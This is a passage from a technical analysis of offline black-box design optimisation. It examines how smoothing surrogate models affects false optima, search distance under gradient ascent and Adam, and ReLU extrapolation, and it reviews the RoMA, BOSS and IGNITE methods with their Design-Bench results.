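The true score again equals x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that, with designs limited to the range from 0 to 3. In the first case, the records still cover only designs from 0 to 1, but the unsmoothed surrogate adds a triangular spike to the line f̂(x) = x. The spike starts at x = 1.15, peaks 3 above the line at x = 1.2 and ends at x = 1.25. The surrogate's highest prediction is therefore 4.2, at x = 1.2, where the true score is 0.8.

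Capping the surrogate's Lipschitz constant at L̂ = 1 removes the spike, because its sides have a slope of about 60. If training keeps the line, whose slope is within the cap, the highest prediction is again at x = 3, where it is 4 too high. The false optimum has then moved from 0.2 beyond the data to 2 beyond it, and the design is worse than before.

In the second case, the records cover designs from 0 to 2. The surrogate matches the true score except at the same spike, which lies between neighbouring records at 1.15 and 1.25. Its highest prediction is again at x = 1.2. Smoothing to L̂ = 1 removes the spike, and the surrogate then peaks at x = 1, the true optimum.

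| Records cover | Surrogate | Best predicted design | Predicted score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | with spike | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 0 to 1 | smoothed | 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 0 to 2 | with spike | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | smoothed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both cases have the same spike and cap, but they differ in whether the fitted trend is still rising where the data end. When the records stop at x = 1, the trend is still rising and the search follows it to the edge of the permitted range, whereas by x = 2 the trend has already turned down. More generally, if the smoothed surrogate is accurate to within δ over the region the records cover, and its highest prediction lies in that region, the gap at the chosen design is at most δ. If the highest prediction lies outside that region, accuracy on the records does not bound the gap.

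An engineer can check the trend without the true objective by calculating the smoothed surrogate's slope at the outermost records, in the direction away from the data. A positive slope is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the search will fail. If the true score equaled x all the way to 3, the records from 0 to 1 would be the same, and the search that ends at x = 3 would have found the best design.

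Where gradient ascent ends up also depends on where it starts. A smoothed surrogate might peak at 1.0 in the middle of the data, then dip, and by the edge of the data be at 0.5 and rising with a slope of 0.2. If that slope continues, the prediction passes 1.0 after another 2.5 units. Gradient ascent stays at the middle peak if it starts from a record nearby, but leaves the data if it starts from a record near the edge.

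A gap inside the data is much less dangerous than an edge. Design-Bench hides the highest-scoring Ant designs, and likewise hiding the top 40 per cent of scores in the second case would remove everything between 0.6 and 1.4. A surrogate that fits the remaining records with L̂ = 1 can rise by at most 0.4 from either side of this gap, so it cannot predict more than 1, the true maximum. The cap works well here because the prediction has to come back down to meet the records on the far side. There are no such records beyond an edge, and with 60 design variables the data can end in many directions.

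### How far the search can travel

A surrogate's highest prediction is only where a search might end up. Gradient ascent starts from a recorded design and takes a limited number of steps. Step t has length η‖∇f̂(x_t)‖, which is at most ηL̂, so after T steps

‖x_T − x_0‖ ≤ ηL̂T.

For continuous designs, Trabucco and colleagues use η = 0.05 and 50 steps in their work on conservative surrogates. At that step size, travelling 5 units takes at least 10 steps with L̂ = 10 and at least 50 with L̂ = 2. With L̂ = 1, a 50-step search must end within 2.5 units of its starting record, which also limits the linear error bound. Smoothing therefore gives protection if the step size and number of steps stay fixed. But a longer run undoes it, since halving L̂ and doubling T leaves the limit on distance unchanged.

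The cap also slows the search only where the surrogate was steeper than the cap. In the first case of the example, the trend has a slope of 1 before and after smoothing, so a search with η = 0.05 moves along it at 0.05 per step on both surrogates. If both searches start from a record at x = 0.98, the search on the smoothed surrogate reaches the boundary at x = 3 after 41 steps. The search on the unsmoothed surrogate reaches x = 1.18 after four steps, on the side of the spike, where the slope is 61. Its fifth step is 3.05 long and takes it over the spike to the boundary. Both searches end at the same bad design, and smoothing only delays the arrival by 36 steps.

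A step size of 0.0005 changes the comparison. The unsmoothed search reaches the spike after about 340 steps and then stays within about 0.03 of its tip. After 500 steps, the smoothed search is at x = 1.23, where the prediction is 1.23 and the true score is 0.77. This gap of 0.46 is much smaller than the gap at the spike, but the design is only about as good as before. By 4,040 steps, the smoothed search is at the boundary and the gap is 4. Anyone who stopped the experiment at 500 steps would have concluded that smoothing nearly closed the gap.

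Tuning the step size η can also cancel the delay. Trabucco and colleagues found that gradient ascent produces designs that don't maximise the prediction if η is too large, so they choose the largest η at which successive designs still follow the gradient. A smoother surrogate often bends less sharply, so this rule may select a larger η for it. If smoothing only divides every prediction by 5, multiplying η by 5 gives exactly the same path.

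Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, observe that the best designs found by plain gradient ascent on a neural network usually lie far from the dataset. They also point out that the performance of methods with a fixed number of steps depends heavily on when the search stops, and that the right number of steps for a new task is uncertain.

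### Adam and normalised steps

The limit on distance depends on L̂ only because plain gradient ascent takes longer steps where the model is steeper. A normalised search divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length η. With η = 0.05, travelling 5 units takes at least 100 steps whether L̂ is 10, 2 or 0.1.

Adam, an optimiser designed for training neural networks, has a similar effect. For each design variable it keeps a running average m̂ of recent slopes and a running average v̂ of their squares, both corrected for having started at zero. It then moves the variable by

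α m̂ / √v̂,

where α is the step size. If every slope becomes ten times smaller, m̂ and √v̂ both become ten times smaller and the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014), the paper by Kingma and Ba that introduced the method, gives α as an approximate limit on how far each variable moves per step. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) describes the rescaled slope as roughly +1 or −1. On a straight trend, Adam therefore moves at about α per step, whether the slope is 1 or 0.1.

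The cancellation isn't complete. Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant stops the search where the surrogate is almost perfectly flat. Adam also takes shorter steps when a steep stretch gives way to a gentle one, because v̂ still includes the earlier slopes. If the slope is 1 for the first 100 steps and 0.1 for the next 100, the last step at Adam's usual settings is only about 0.14α. A surrogate that is gentle from the start still gets full-length steps.

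Smoothing may even make Adam travel further. *Adam* notes that steps shrink when the gradient has a low signal-to-noise ratio. On a bumpy surrogate, the slope along a variable may keep changing sign as the search moves, so positive and negative slopes cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, which averages their squares. If smoothing removes the bumps, the slope keeps the same sign and the steps grow towards α.

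With many variables, Adam also gives more weight to small errors than plain gradient ascent does. Suppose a surrogate has a correct slope of 1 along one variable and false slopes of 0.05 along 59 others. By the time plain gradient ascent has moved the first variable by 1, it has moved each of the others by 0.05, a combined sideways distance of about 0.4. Adam moves all 60 variables at about the same speed, so its sideways distance is about 7.7. A cap that keeps false slopes small therefore helps plain gradient ascent much more than Adam.

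This matters for RoMA (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021), an offline method built on smoothness. RoMA searches with Adam for 300 steps, with an initial step size of 0.003 for the Ant task. Steps of full length would move each of the task's 60 variables by about 0.9, for a total distance of about 7. This estimate doesn't depend on L̂. The actual distance is probably smaller, because RoMA shortens its steps as the prediction rises.

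### Why the climb may meet no peak

In the first case of the example, the surrogate continued the trend in a straight line beyond the data. A slope cap of 1 would also have allowed the prediction to level off or fall. We have good reason to expect ReLU networks to extrapolate in a straight line, at least far from the data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and is linear, up to a constant, in each. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. A ray from the origin therefore eventually stays in a single region. From that point on, the prediction along the ray rises or falls at a constant rate, or stays constant. The same holds for rays from other starting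 points and for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Trabucco and colleagues use leaky ReLU in their surrogates.

Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input to a ReLU classifier makes its confidence in one class approach 100 per cent. Similarly, the prediction of a surrogate with a single output rises or falls without limit along a ray, unless its final slope is exactly zero. Spectral normalisation limits this slope but doesn't make it zero, since a normalised ReLU network is still a ReLU network. The gradient is constant within each linear region, so gradient ascent moves in a straight line there and can meet a peak only where regions join, as at x = 1 in the second case.

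The argument doesn't establish how far from the data the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the slope of a very wide two-layer ReLU network along a ray approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks with two or four layers on curved functions of 1, 2 or 8 variables, such as quadratics and cosines, in over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each network they chose 5,000 random directions and recorded its predictions from the edge of the training range out to about ten times the size of the range. Although the networks had learned curved functions inside the range, a straight line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation outside it (an R² above 0.99) in over 96 per cent of the results.

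Xu and colleagues conclude that along most directions the prediction becomes linear immediately outside the training data. Their R² figures are weaker evidence for this near the edge of the data than far from it. If a prediction rose for the first 0.3 range lengths and then fell at the same rate for the remaining 9.7, a linear fit would still have an R² above 0.99, but a search on that surrogate would stop where the prediction began to fall. Their functions also had at most 8 variables, far fewer than the Ant's 60.

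Extrapolating in a straight line can be correct. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough training points spread in every direction from the origin. When they held one variable constant in the training data, or restricted some variables to positive values, the errors outside the training range became much larger. Records that lie near a thin surface also fail to cover every direction, so a search can follow a false slope off the surface even if the true objective is linear.

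RoMA's surrogate uses softplus, a rounded version of ReLU given by log(1 + e^z). Softplus differs from ReLU by at most 0.69, at z = 0, and by less than 0.01 when |z| > 5. Along a ray, the input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate or stays constant. Each unit's output therefore approaches a straight line or a constant, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. So an ordinary feedforward softplus network also approaches a straight line along every ray, although it is not exactly linear in any region.

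It is less clear how soon a softplus network becomes nearly linear, because Xu and colleagues tested ReLU, tanh, cosine and quadratic activations but not softplus. A tight slope cap probably delays it. If the input to a neuron changes by only 0.5 per unit of distance, the search must travel 10 units to move that input from 0 to 5. A smoothed softplus surrogate may therefore still be curved where a search stops, and it may have a peak there that a ReLU network would lack.

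Other network designs behave differently far from the data. Tanh levels off at −1 and +1, so a tanh network approaches a constant along every ray. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, the bumps and the output are close to zero. A surrogate of this kind may still have a false peak near the data, but its output cannot grow without limit as the input moves away.

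### Evidence that predictions return to the average

Experiments with high-dimensional inputs seem to contradict the straight-line picture. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended to move towards a constant close to the best single prediction a model could make while ignoring its input, which for squared error is the average training score. In the experiment closest to offline optimisation, the networks learned to predict the reward for each answer to a classification question (+1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining). These predictions also moved towards the average reward for each option as the inputs became less familiar.

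Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that overlap less with the directions the weights respond to, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the network's constant terms, which add up to roughly the average prediction.

If a surrogate's predictions moved back toward the average recorded score as the search left the data, they would fall below the best recorded score and the climb would end nearby. This would help a great deal, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of their inputs, for example by rotating images, adding noise or substituting sketches for photographs, and their theory covers only inputs of limited length. Hein and colleagues and Xu and colleagues moved the input outwards without limit, as a search following an upward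 trend would. Second, and more seriously, Kang and colleagues found that the pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are the kind that gradient ascent on a surrogate produces. The search may well select a design with a very high prediction even if a random design far from the data would get an average one.

### Where a long run ends

If the surrogate keeps rising, the search ends at the boundary of the permitted region or wherever it runs out of steps. When each variable has its own limits, a linear trend is highest at a corner, where every variable with a nonzero slope is at one of its limits. If the Ant's 60 variables may each vary by up to 2 standard deviations from the mean, a corner is about 15.5 units from the mean, compared with about 7.7 for a typical record. A false slope of 0.05 along each variable adds 6 standard deviations to the predicted score between the mean and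 the highest corner, although the gradient's length is just 0.39. Plain gradient ascent with η = 0.05 takes 800 steps to cover this distance, and Adam with α = 0.05 takes about 40.

When designs are sequences of letters, the search can keep moving through the latent space without changing the design. Yu and colleagues search a latent space of 32 numbers, and their decoder chooses the most likely letter at each position. The decoder uses leaky ReLU, so by the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the probability of one letter at each position approaches 1 along almost any ray. The decoded sequence eventually stops changing, but a surrogate that trends upward along the ray keeps predicting higher scores for it, so the gap between predicted and true score grows.

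A gradient penalty can stop the search on a plateau. Before each step, RoMA adjusts the surrogate's weights to shorten the gradient at the current design, with a second term that keeps the prediction there from changing much. RoMA penalises the whole length of the gradient and so pulls it towards zero, whereas a penalty that applies only to slopes above K does nothing to flatten a slope of K/2. The effect is limited on the Ant task, where the adjustment can change each layer's weights by at most 0.5 per cent of their overall size. Adam may also restore some of the speed that the search loses to the penalty.

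When gradient ascent stops on a plateau, the quality of the design depends on where the plateau begins. If a penalty makes the surrogate flat from x = 1 onwards in the first case of the example, plain gradient ascent stops at or just past x = 1, which is an excellent result. If the plateau begins at x = 1.5 instead, the search stops there, with a prediction of 1.5 and a true score of 0.5. The records from x = 0 to x = 1 give no way to distinguish these two surrogates.

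The search may also stop on a low ridge just beyond the data, where the surrogate continues the trend for a short distance and then turns down. A softplus network that is still bending could produce such a ridge, as could a radial basis function network returning to its constant value. If the prediction in the first case turns down at x = 1.3, the search stops there with a predicted score of 1.3 and a true score of 0.7. The gap of 0.6 is much smaller than the spike's 3.4, but the design's true score is lower than that of the design at the spike (0.8) and well below the best record (1). If the surrogate's errors on held-out records are around 0.05, a gap of 0.6 is still large enough for the ridge to count as a false optimum that has moved.

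Sometimes it is the step-size schedule that ends the search. RoMA sets the step size at step t to

η_t = η_0 (1 − (f̂(x_t) − y_0) / (Nσ)),

where y_0 is the score at the start, σ is the standard deviation of the recorded scores and N is a constant, for which Yu and colleagues suggest at least 4. With N = 4, the step size halves when the prediction is 2σ above the starting score and reaches zero at 4σ. Suppose that the surrogate is an endless straight slope on which a full step raises the prediction by 0.018σ. After 300 steps the predicted gain is about 3σ instead of 5.4σ, and the steps are about a quarter of their original length. A graph of this search would appear to level off near a peak, although the surrogate has none.

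### What a small gradient shows

A small gradient at the end of a search means that small changes to the design hardly affect the prediction, but the true score may still be changing quickly. On the ridge at x = 1.3, the surrogate's slope is zero, but the true score falls by 1 per unit of distance, so moving back towards the data would improve the design. The gradient is also zero on the plateau that begins at x = 1.5, where the design is even worse.

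The size of the gradient also depends on the cap. A surrogate with L̂ = 0.01 has a gradient norm of at most 0.01 everywhere, including at the worst designs. RoMA's adjustment before each step directly minimises the gradient at the current design, so a small gradient there may be due more to the adjustment than to where the search is.

Good designs don't always have small gradients either. In the second case, the smoothed surrogate's slope is +1 just before the true optimum at x = 1 and −1 just after it, so plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across the optimum and never reaches a point with a small gradient. The bad design at x = 3 in the first case also has a slope of 1, and the search stops there only because the permitted range ends.

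An engineer can often find out why a search stopped by restarting it from its endpoint with the original step size. If the design keeps changing, the step-size schedule or the step count had ended the search. If several variables are at their limits, the boundary stopped it. Neither check gives the design's true score, which has to be measured or, on a benchmark, obtained from the oracle.

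## Ablation experiments that vary smoothness

The one-variable examples show that smoothing can remove a false optimum or move it, but not which happens more often on real design tasks. An ablation experiment could measure this by comparing searches on surrogates that differ only in smoothness. Tests of three published methods come close to this comparison. RoMA trains and adjusts its surrogate so that the prediction changes slowly with the design. BOSS and IGNITE instead make the average prediction change slowly with the surrogate's weights, and their papers test the effect on eleven search methods.

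### How RoMA smooths its surrogate

RoMA smooths its surrogate during training and again at every step of the search. During training, Yu and colleagues use input noise, here a Gaussian vector δ added to each recorded design. They also require the surrogate to fit these noisy records after the worst possible small change to its weights. If θ stands for the surrogate's weights and θ̃ for the changed ones, the training loss is

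max over θ̃ in B(θ) of the average of (f̂(x_i + δ; θ̃) − y_i)².

The set B(θ) contains every choice of weights in which no layer has changed by more than a fraction ε of its size, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Each training update first takes 20 small steps within B(θ) that increase the loss, then uses the gradient of the loss at the resulting weights to update the original ones. The trained surrogate should therefore still fit the records if its weights shift slightly. Yu and colleagues include this procedure because earlier experiments had linked such tolerance to weight changes with better resistance to adversarial examples.

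A linear surrogate shows how much smoothing input noise and worst-case weight changes each add. Suppose f̂(x) = w·x fits every record exactly, and the design variables are uncorrelated with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Input noise of standard deviation s adds about s²‖w‖² to the loss, and the worst-case weight change adds about ε²‖w‖². Both terms penalise steep surrogates, but ε is at most 0.005 in RoMA's main experiments, so the weight term is at most about 0.000025‖w‖². Weight changes may have a larger effect in a network with several layers, where a change in one layer passes through the others.

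Because input noise acts only near the records, RoMA adjusts the surrogate again before each search step. At the current design x_t it looks for weights θ_t in B(θ) that minimise

‖∇f̂(x_t; θ̃)‖ + α (f̂(x_t; θ̃) − f̂(x_t; θ_{t−1}))²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the design and α is 1 in the main experiments. The gradient term flattens the surrogate there, and the consistency term holds its prediction close to the one that the previous step's weights give. After 100 small steps towards this minimum, RoMA moves the design using the adjusted surrogate, then repeats the adjustment at the new design. The adjusted weights must always stay within B(θ), around the weights from training, so the changes can't build up over the 300 steps of a search.

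These adjustments are small. The limit is 0.5 per cent per layer on the Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper tasks and 0.05 per cent on the other three, because Yu and colleagues choose the largest ε at which training remains stable. In a linear surrogate, changing the weights by 0.5 per cent shortens the gradient by at most 0.5 per cent. RoMA sets no limit on the Lipschitz constant, and a surrogate that is very steep after training will still be steep during the search.

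### RoMA against plain gradient ascent

Yu and colleagues tested RoMA on six tasks from an earlier release of Design-Bench and averaged the scores over 16 runs. One task, GFP, is to design a fluorescent protein of 238 amino acids. The table gives true scores in each task's own units. The averages in the last row use scores rescaled so that the worst record is 0 and the best is 1.

| Task | Best record | Best of 128, gradient ascent | Best of 128, RoMA | Median, gradient ascent | Median, RoMA |
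|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | 3.152 | 2.894 | 3.357 | 2.894 | 3.230 |
| Molecule | 6.558 | 6.636 | 6.890 | 6.401 | 6.160 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 103.9 | 54.1 | 69.0 |
| Hopper | 1,361.6 | 1,050.8 | 2,466.5 | 185.0 | 560.1 |
| Ant | 108.5 | 399.9 | 468.5 | 318.0 | 370.8 |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 390.7 | 384.3 | 255.3 | 252.4 |
| Rescaled average | 1.000 | 1.237 | 1.705 | 0.862 | 1.103 |

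RoMA's best design beats that of plain gradient ascent on five tasks. On D'Kitty the difference is only 6.4, with standard deviations of about 50, so neither method is clearly better. Hopper has a large influence on the average. If the worst recorded Hopper controller scores close to zero, Hopper accounts for more than a third of the difference between the averages of 1.237 and 1.705.

RoMA's median designs, which show where a typical search ends, are less impressive. The median is worse than the best recorded design on Hopper (560 against 1,362), Superconductor and Molecule, and on Molecule it is also worse than the median from plain gradient ascent. Yu and colleagues report that the 70th percentile of RoMA's Superconductor designs and the 96th percentile of its Molecule designs still beat the best recorded design, so roughly 30 and 4 per cent of the designs were improvements. Most searches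 on these tasks ended at a design worse than the best one already recorded, even though the surrogate was smoothed at every step.

The table isn't a controlled test of smoothness, because Yu and colleagues took most of the baseline numbers from earlier papers and RoMA differs from the baselines in other ways. The gradient ascent baseline uses an ensemble of surrogates, whereas RoMA uses a single three-layer network with 64 units per layer and softplus activations. RoMA also has its own step-size rule and searches a latent space when designs are discrete. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered RoMA's scores.

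Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later got a different ranking of the two methods in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*. They ran both on six Design-Bench tasks, with hyperparameters from the benchmark's own paper, and RoMA's best design was worse than plain gradient ascent's on five. RoMA scored 0.821 on D'Kitty, where gradient ascent scored 0.871, and 0.665 on the task with eight-letter DNA sequences, where gradient ascent scored 0.980. The exception was Ant, where RoMA scored 0.574 and gradient ascent 0.299.

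These figures come from a later release of the benchmark, in which the Ant task had changed a great deal, so they don't show that the earlier figures were wrong. In the earlier release, plain gradient ascent found bodies almost four times as good as the best record, while in the later one it doesn't match the best record, which scores 0.565. Smoothing helped most on Ant, but even there RoMA's median design in the later comparison scores 0.227, which is better than plain gradient ascent's 0.140 but less than half the best record.

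### The component ablation on Hopper

Yu and colleagues ran three versions of RoMA on the Hopper task to separate the effects of its components. The simplest version trains with input noise only, the next adds the worst-case weight changes during training, and the full method also adjusts the surrogate before each search step. They report that adding the weight changes raised the scores considerably and that adjusting the surrogate raised them further.

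All three versions use input noise, so the experiment has no unsmoothed surrogate to compare with and can't show whether smoothing near the records helps. The largest improvement came from the weight changes, which affect the slope only indirectly. The ablation's other component, the adjustment before each search step, is closer to a test of input smoothness.

A second experiment, also on Hopper, splits that adjustment into its two terms.

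| Adjustment during the search | Best of 128, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Gradient term only | 2,183 ± 330 |
| Consistency term only | 2,082 ± 414 |
| Both terms | 2,467 ± 359 |

With 16 runs, each mean has a standard error of roughly 80 to 100. The full adjustment beats the gradient term alone by 283 (2.3 standard errors of the difference) and the consistency term alone by 385 (2.8 standard errors). The two single-term versions differ by 101, less than one standard error.

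The consistency term, as Yu and colleagues define it, has no effect on its own. It is smallest when the prediction at the current design doesn't change, so the unchanged weights already minimize it. If the adjustment starts from the trained weights, as their appendix describes, the weights never move and the search uses the original surrogate. The score of 2,082 then comes from searching without any adjustment, and the rise of 385 is the paper's best evidence that lowering the input gradient during the search improves the designs.

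The gradient term's small effect on its own is puzzling, since it should flatten the surrogate at least as much as the two terms together. One possible reason is that RoMA's step size depends on the adjusted surrogate's prediction. Without the consistency term, the adjustment can shift that prediction and so change the step length for reasons unrelated to slope. Another possible reason is that RoMA searches with Adam, which largely cancels changes in gradient length, so the gradient term matters only through its effect on the relative sizes or signs of the slopes.

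Yu and colleagues also ran RoMA with four other combinations of ε and α on all six tasks. The best scores ranged from 462 to 470 on Ant and from 103.7 to 106.3 on Superconductor, so the strength of the adjustment made almost no difference on those two tasks. On Hopper they ranged from 2,088 to 2,467. On Ant, the weakest smoothing they tried may already be enough, or RoMA's advantage over plain gradient ascent may come from something else, such as the softplus network or the step-size rule.

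None of these experiments reports the surrogate's predictions for the designs the search found, so the improvement of 385 on Hopper could have come from the search reaching an accurate peak or from it stopping earlier on the way to a false one.

### BOSS and IGNITE

BOSS and IGNITE are regularisers, extra terms in a surrogate's training loss that work with many different search methods. Dao and colleagues introduced BOSS in the 2024 paper. IGNITE comes from Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*. Both start from the surrogate's average prediction over the recorded designs,

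h(w) = (1/N) Σ f̂(x_i; w),

where w is the list of all the surrogate's weights. IGNITE measures how far this average can move when the weights change by a vector δ of length at most ρ:

R(w) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of |h(w + δ) − h(w)|.

BOSS changes the weights by a random Gaussian vector γ and measures the probability that the average moves by at least a threshold α:

S(w) = Pr(|h(w + γ) − h(w)| ≥ α).

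The two measures are almost the same, and both regularisers work by reducing the length of the same vector, ∇h(w), which lists the slopes of the average prediction with respect to the weights. A small change δ in the weights moves the average by about ∇h(w)·δ, so IGNITE's measure is about ρ‖∇h(w)‖. If BOSS's random changes have mean 0 and standard deviation s for each weight, the average moves by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s‖∇h(w)‖. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the probability S(w) is about 32 per cent when ‖∇h(w)‖ is 10, about 5 per cent when it is 5, and less than one in a million when it is 2.

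IGNITE trains the surrogate to fit the records subject to the limit ρ‖∇h(w)‖ ≤ c. With the settings ρ = 0.05 and c = 0.1, ‖∇h(w)‖ may be at most 2. Each training step takes a random batch of records and calculates three gradients with respect to the weights:

- g_1, the gradient of the fitting loss;
- g_2, the gradient of the average prediction;
- g_3, the gradient of the average prediction after the weights have moved a short distance r in the direction of g_2.

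The difference (g_3 − g_2)/r approximates how ‖∇h(w)‖ changes with the weights, without the cost of calculating all the second derivatives. The update then moves the weights against

g_1 + λρ(g_3 − g_2)/r.

The penalty weight λ rises when ρ‖g_2‖ is above the limit c and falls when ρ‖g_2‖ is below it. The algorithm as printed allows λ to become negative, and training would then increase the sensitivity towards the limit.

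BOSS uses two opposing updates. The first adjusts the mean and standard deviation of the random weight changes, within narrow limits, to raise the probability S(w) of a shift of at least α. The second adjusts the surrogate to lower S(w) while still fitting the records. Because S(w) is awkward to differentiate, BOSS trains a small network to predict which weight changes will produce such a shift and uses that network's gradients for the first update. For the second update, it replaces S(w) with an upper bound, the average of min(1, (∇h(w)·γ/α)²) over 100 random weight changes.

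The IGNITE paper justifies its approach by assuming that the true objective is itself a network of the same form as the surrogate, with weights close to the surrogate's. If no nearby weights change the predictions much, the surrogate's predictions must then be close to the true scores. This is a strong assumption when "nearby" means within a distance of 0.05 in weight space. R(w) also concerns only the average prediction. A surrogate that is 5 too high on half the designs and 5 too low on the other half has the correct average, but a search would favor the designs it overestimates.

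Dao and colleagues also prove that low sensitivity on the records implies low sensitivity on unseen designs, provided there are enough records for the number of weights. The proof assumes that the records are a random sample of the designs to which the result applies, but a gradient search does not choose its designs at random. The proof also requires the average prediction to curve upwards in every direction as the weights change. Dao and colleagues construct a special surrogate that meets this condition, but a linear surrogate does not, because its average prediction has no curvature.

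The paper does measure the surrogate's sensitivity to its weights at the designs that searches produce. For gradient ascent on ten-letter DNA sequences, IGNITE reduced this sensitivity from 1.07 to 0.63. The best score rose only from 0.651 to 0.653, and the median from 0.467 to 0.469. On this task, at least, making the surrogate much less sensitive did not lead the search to noticeably better designs.

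### Steep surrogates with no weight sensitivity

A low value of R(w) or S(w) does not limit how fast the prediction changes with the design. For example, if the surrogate is linear, f̂(x; w) = w·x, and the records are centred so that each design variable averages zero, then the average design x̄ is zero. The average prediction, w·x̄, is therefore zero for every w, so both measures are zero however steep the surrogate is.

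For example, with one design variable and records at x = −1 and x = 1, a surrogate with slope w = 1,000 has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 and predicts −1,000 and 1,000. Raising the slope by 0.05 changes the predictions to −1,000.05 and 1,000.05, but their average is still zero. Adding a constant term b to the surrogate makes the average sensitive to b, but this sensitivity is the same for every w, so the regulariser still does not favour a gentle slope.

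The fitting loss would rule out a slope of 1,000 if the recorded scores lay between 0 and 1. It can't do the same beyond the records. In the earlier example with records from 0 to 1 and a true score that turns down at x = 1, consider the surrogate

f̂(x) = x + a max(0, x − 1.1).

The added ReLU unit is zero on every record, so the surrogate fits the records perfectly for any value of a. The unit also stays at zero on the records when its weights change by up to 0.05, the distance used in IGNITE, so IGNITE's measure is the same for a = 0 and a = 100. With a = 100, the surrogate predicts 193 at x = 3, where the true score is −1. A Lipschitz cap of 1 would rule out any positive value of a. Training won't necessarily produce such a unit, but if it did, neither the fitting loss nor the regulariser would correct it.

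Conversely, a surrogate can be smooth in the design but sensitive to its weights. The surrogate f̂(x) = uv, with weights u and v, does not depend on the design x, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. With u = 100 and v = 0.01, it predicts 1 for every design, and the gradient of its average prediction with respect to the weights has length 100. With u = v = 1, the predictions are the same, but the gradient has length about 1.4. Weight sensitivity therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

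A lemma in the BOSS paper makes the relation between smoothness and sensitivity look even less straightforward. Dao and colleagues show that if a weight change moves the average prediction by at least α, it moves the prediction for some record by at least α, and for every record within a distance α/(4L̂) of that one by at least α/2. Here L̂ is the largest Lipschitz constant of the surrogate under the weight changes considered. With α = 0.1, this distance is 0.025 for L̂ = 1 and 0.25 for L̂ = 0.1. In this lemma, a gentler slope spreads the sensitivity over a larger neighbourhood without reducing it.

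The regularisers may still reduce the surrogate's slope with respect to the design as a side effect. In a network, the gradient of the average prediction with respect to one layer's weights contains the later layers' weights as factors, so shrinking ∇h(w) tends to discourage large weights. Smaller weights usually reduce the slope with respect to the design. But neither paper reports that slope, so their experiments can't show how large the effect is.

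### Effects on scores

The IGNITE paper tests eleven search methods on four tasks, and the BOSS paper tests the same methods on those tasks and two more. Both papers report gains as percentages, but each figure is the change in the rescaled score multiplied by 100. A rise from 0.546 to 0.642 is reported as 9.6 per cent, although the relative increase is 18 per cent. The figures below use the same units and average the changes over all eleven methods, including losses and null results.

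| Task | IGNITE, best of 128 | IGNITE, median | BOSS, best of 128 | BOSS, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +2.2 | +0.1 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| D'Kitty | +1.4 | +2.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| DNA, 8 letters | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| DNA, 10 letters | +0.9 | −0.3 | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| Superconductor | not in main test | not in main test | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Molecule | not in main test | not in main test | +0.7 | −0.4 |

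With IGNITE, the best design improved in 35 of 44 cases, stayed the same in five and got worse in four. Dao and colleagues report an average improvement of 1.91, but this covers only the 35 cases that improved. The average over all 44 is about 1.5. The four losses were small, at most 0.7. Two occurred with conservative surrogates, on the two DNA tasks. The other two were a loss of 0.1 on eight-letter sequences with the evolutionary search CMA-ES, and a loss of 0.2 on Ant with ICT, which trains several surrogates to correct one another. Bayesian optimisation showed no change on three of the four tasks.

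The largest gain, the 9.6 on D'Kitty, is uncertain. It comes from REINFORCE, which trains a probability distribution to produce designs with high predictions. The standard deviations over 16 runs were 0.208 without IGNITE and 0.160 with it, so the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. The scores with and without IGNITE are both far below the 0.884 of the best recorded D'Kitty design.

Some of the gains on Ant are too large to be noise. The score for gradient ascent on the lowest prediction in an ensemble of surrogates rose from 0.385 to 0.468, a difference of more than three standard errors. The score for gradient ascent on the ensemble's mean prediction rose from 0.376 to 0.435. Yet neither search produced a body as good as the best one recorded.

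With BOSS, the best design improved in 56 of 66 cases, stayed the same in seven and got worse in three. The paper's average improvement of 2.08 again covers only the successes. It also includes a gain of 30 from REINFORCE on ten-letter DNA sequences, where the best score went from 0.664 to 0.964. No other method scored above 0.692 on that task, with or without BOSS, and REINFORCE's median rose only from 0.468 to 0.472. The average change over the other 65 cases is about 1.3.

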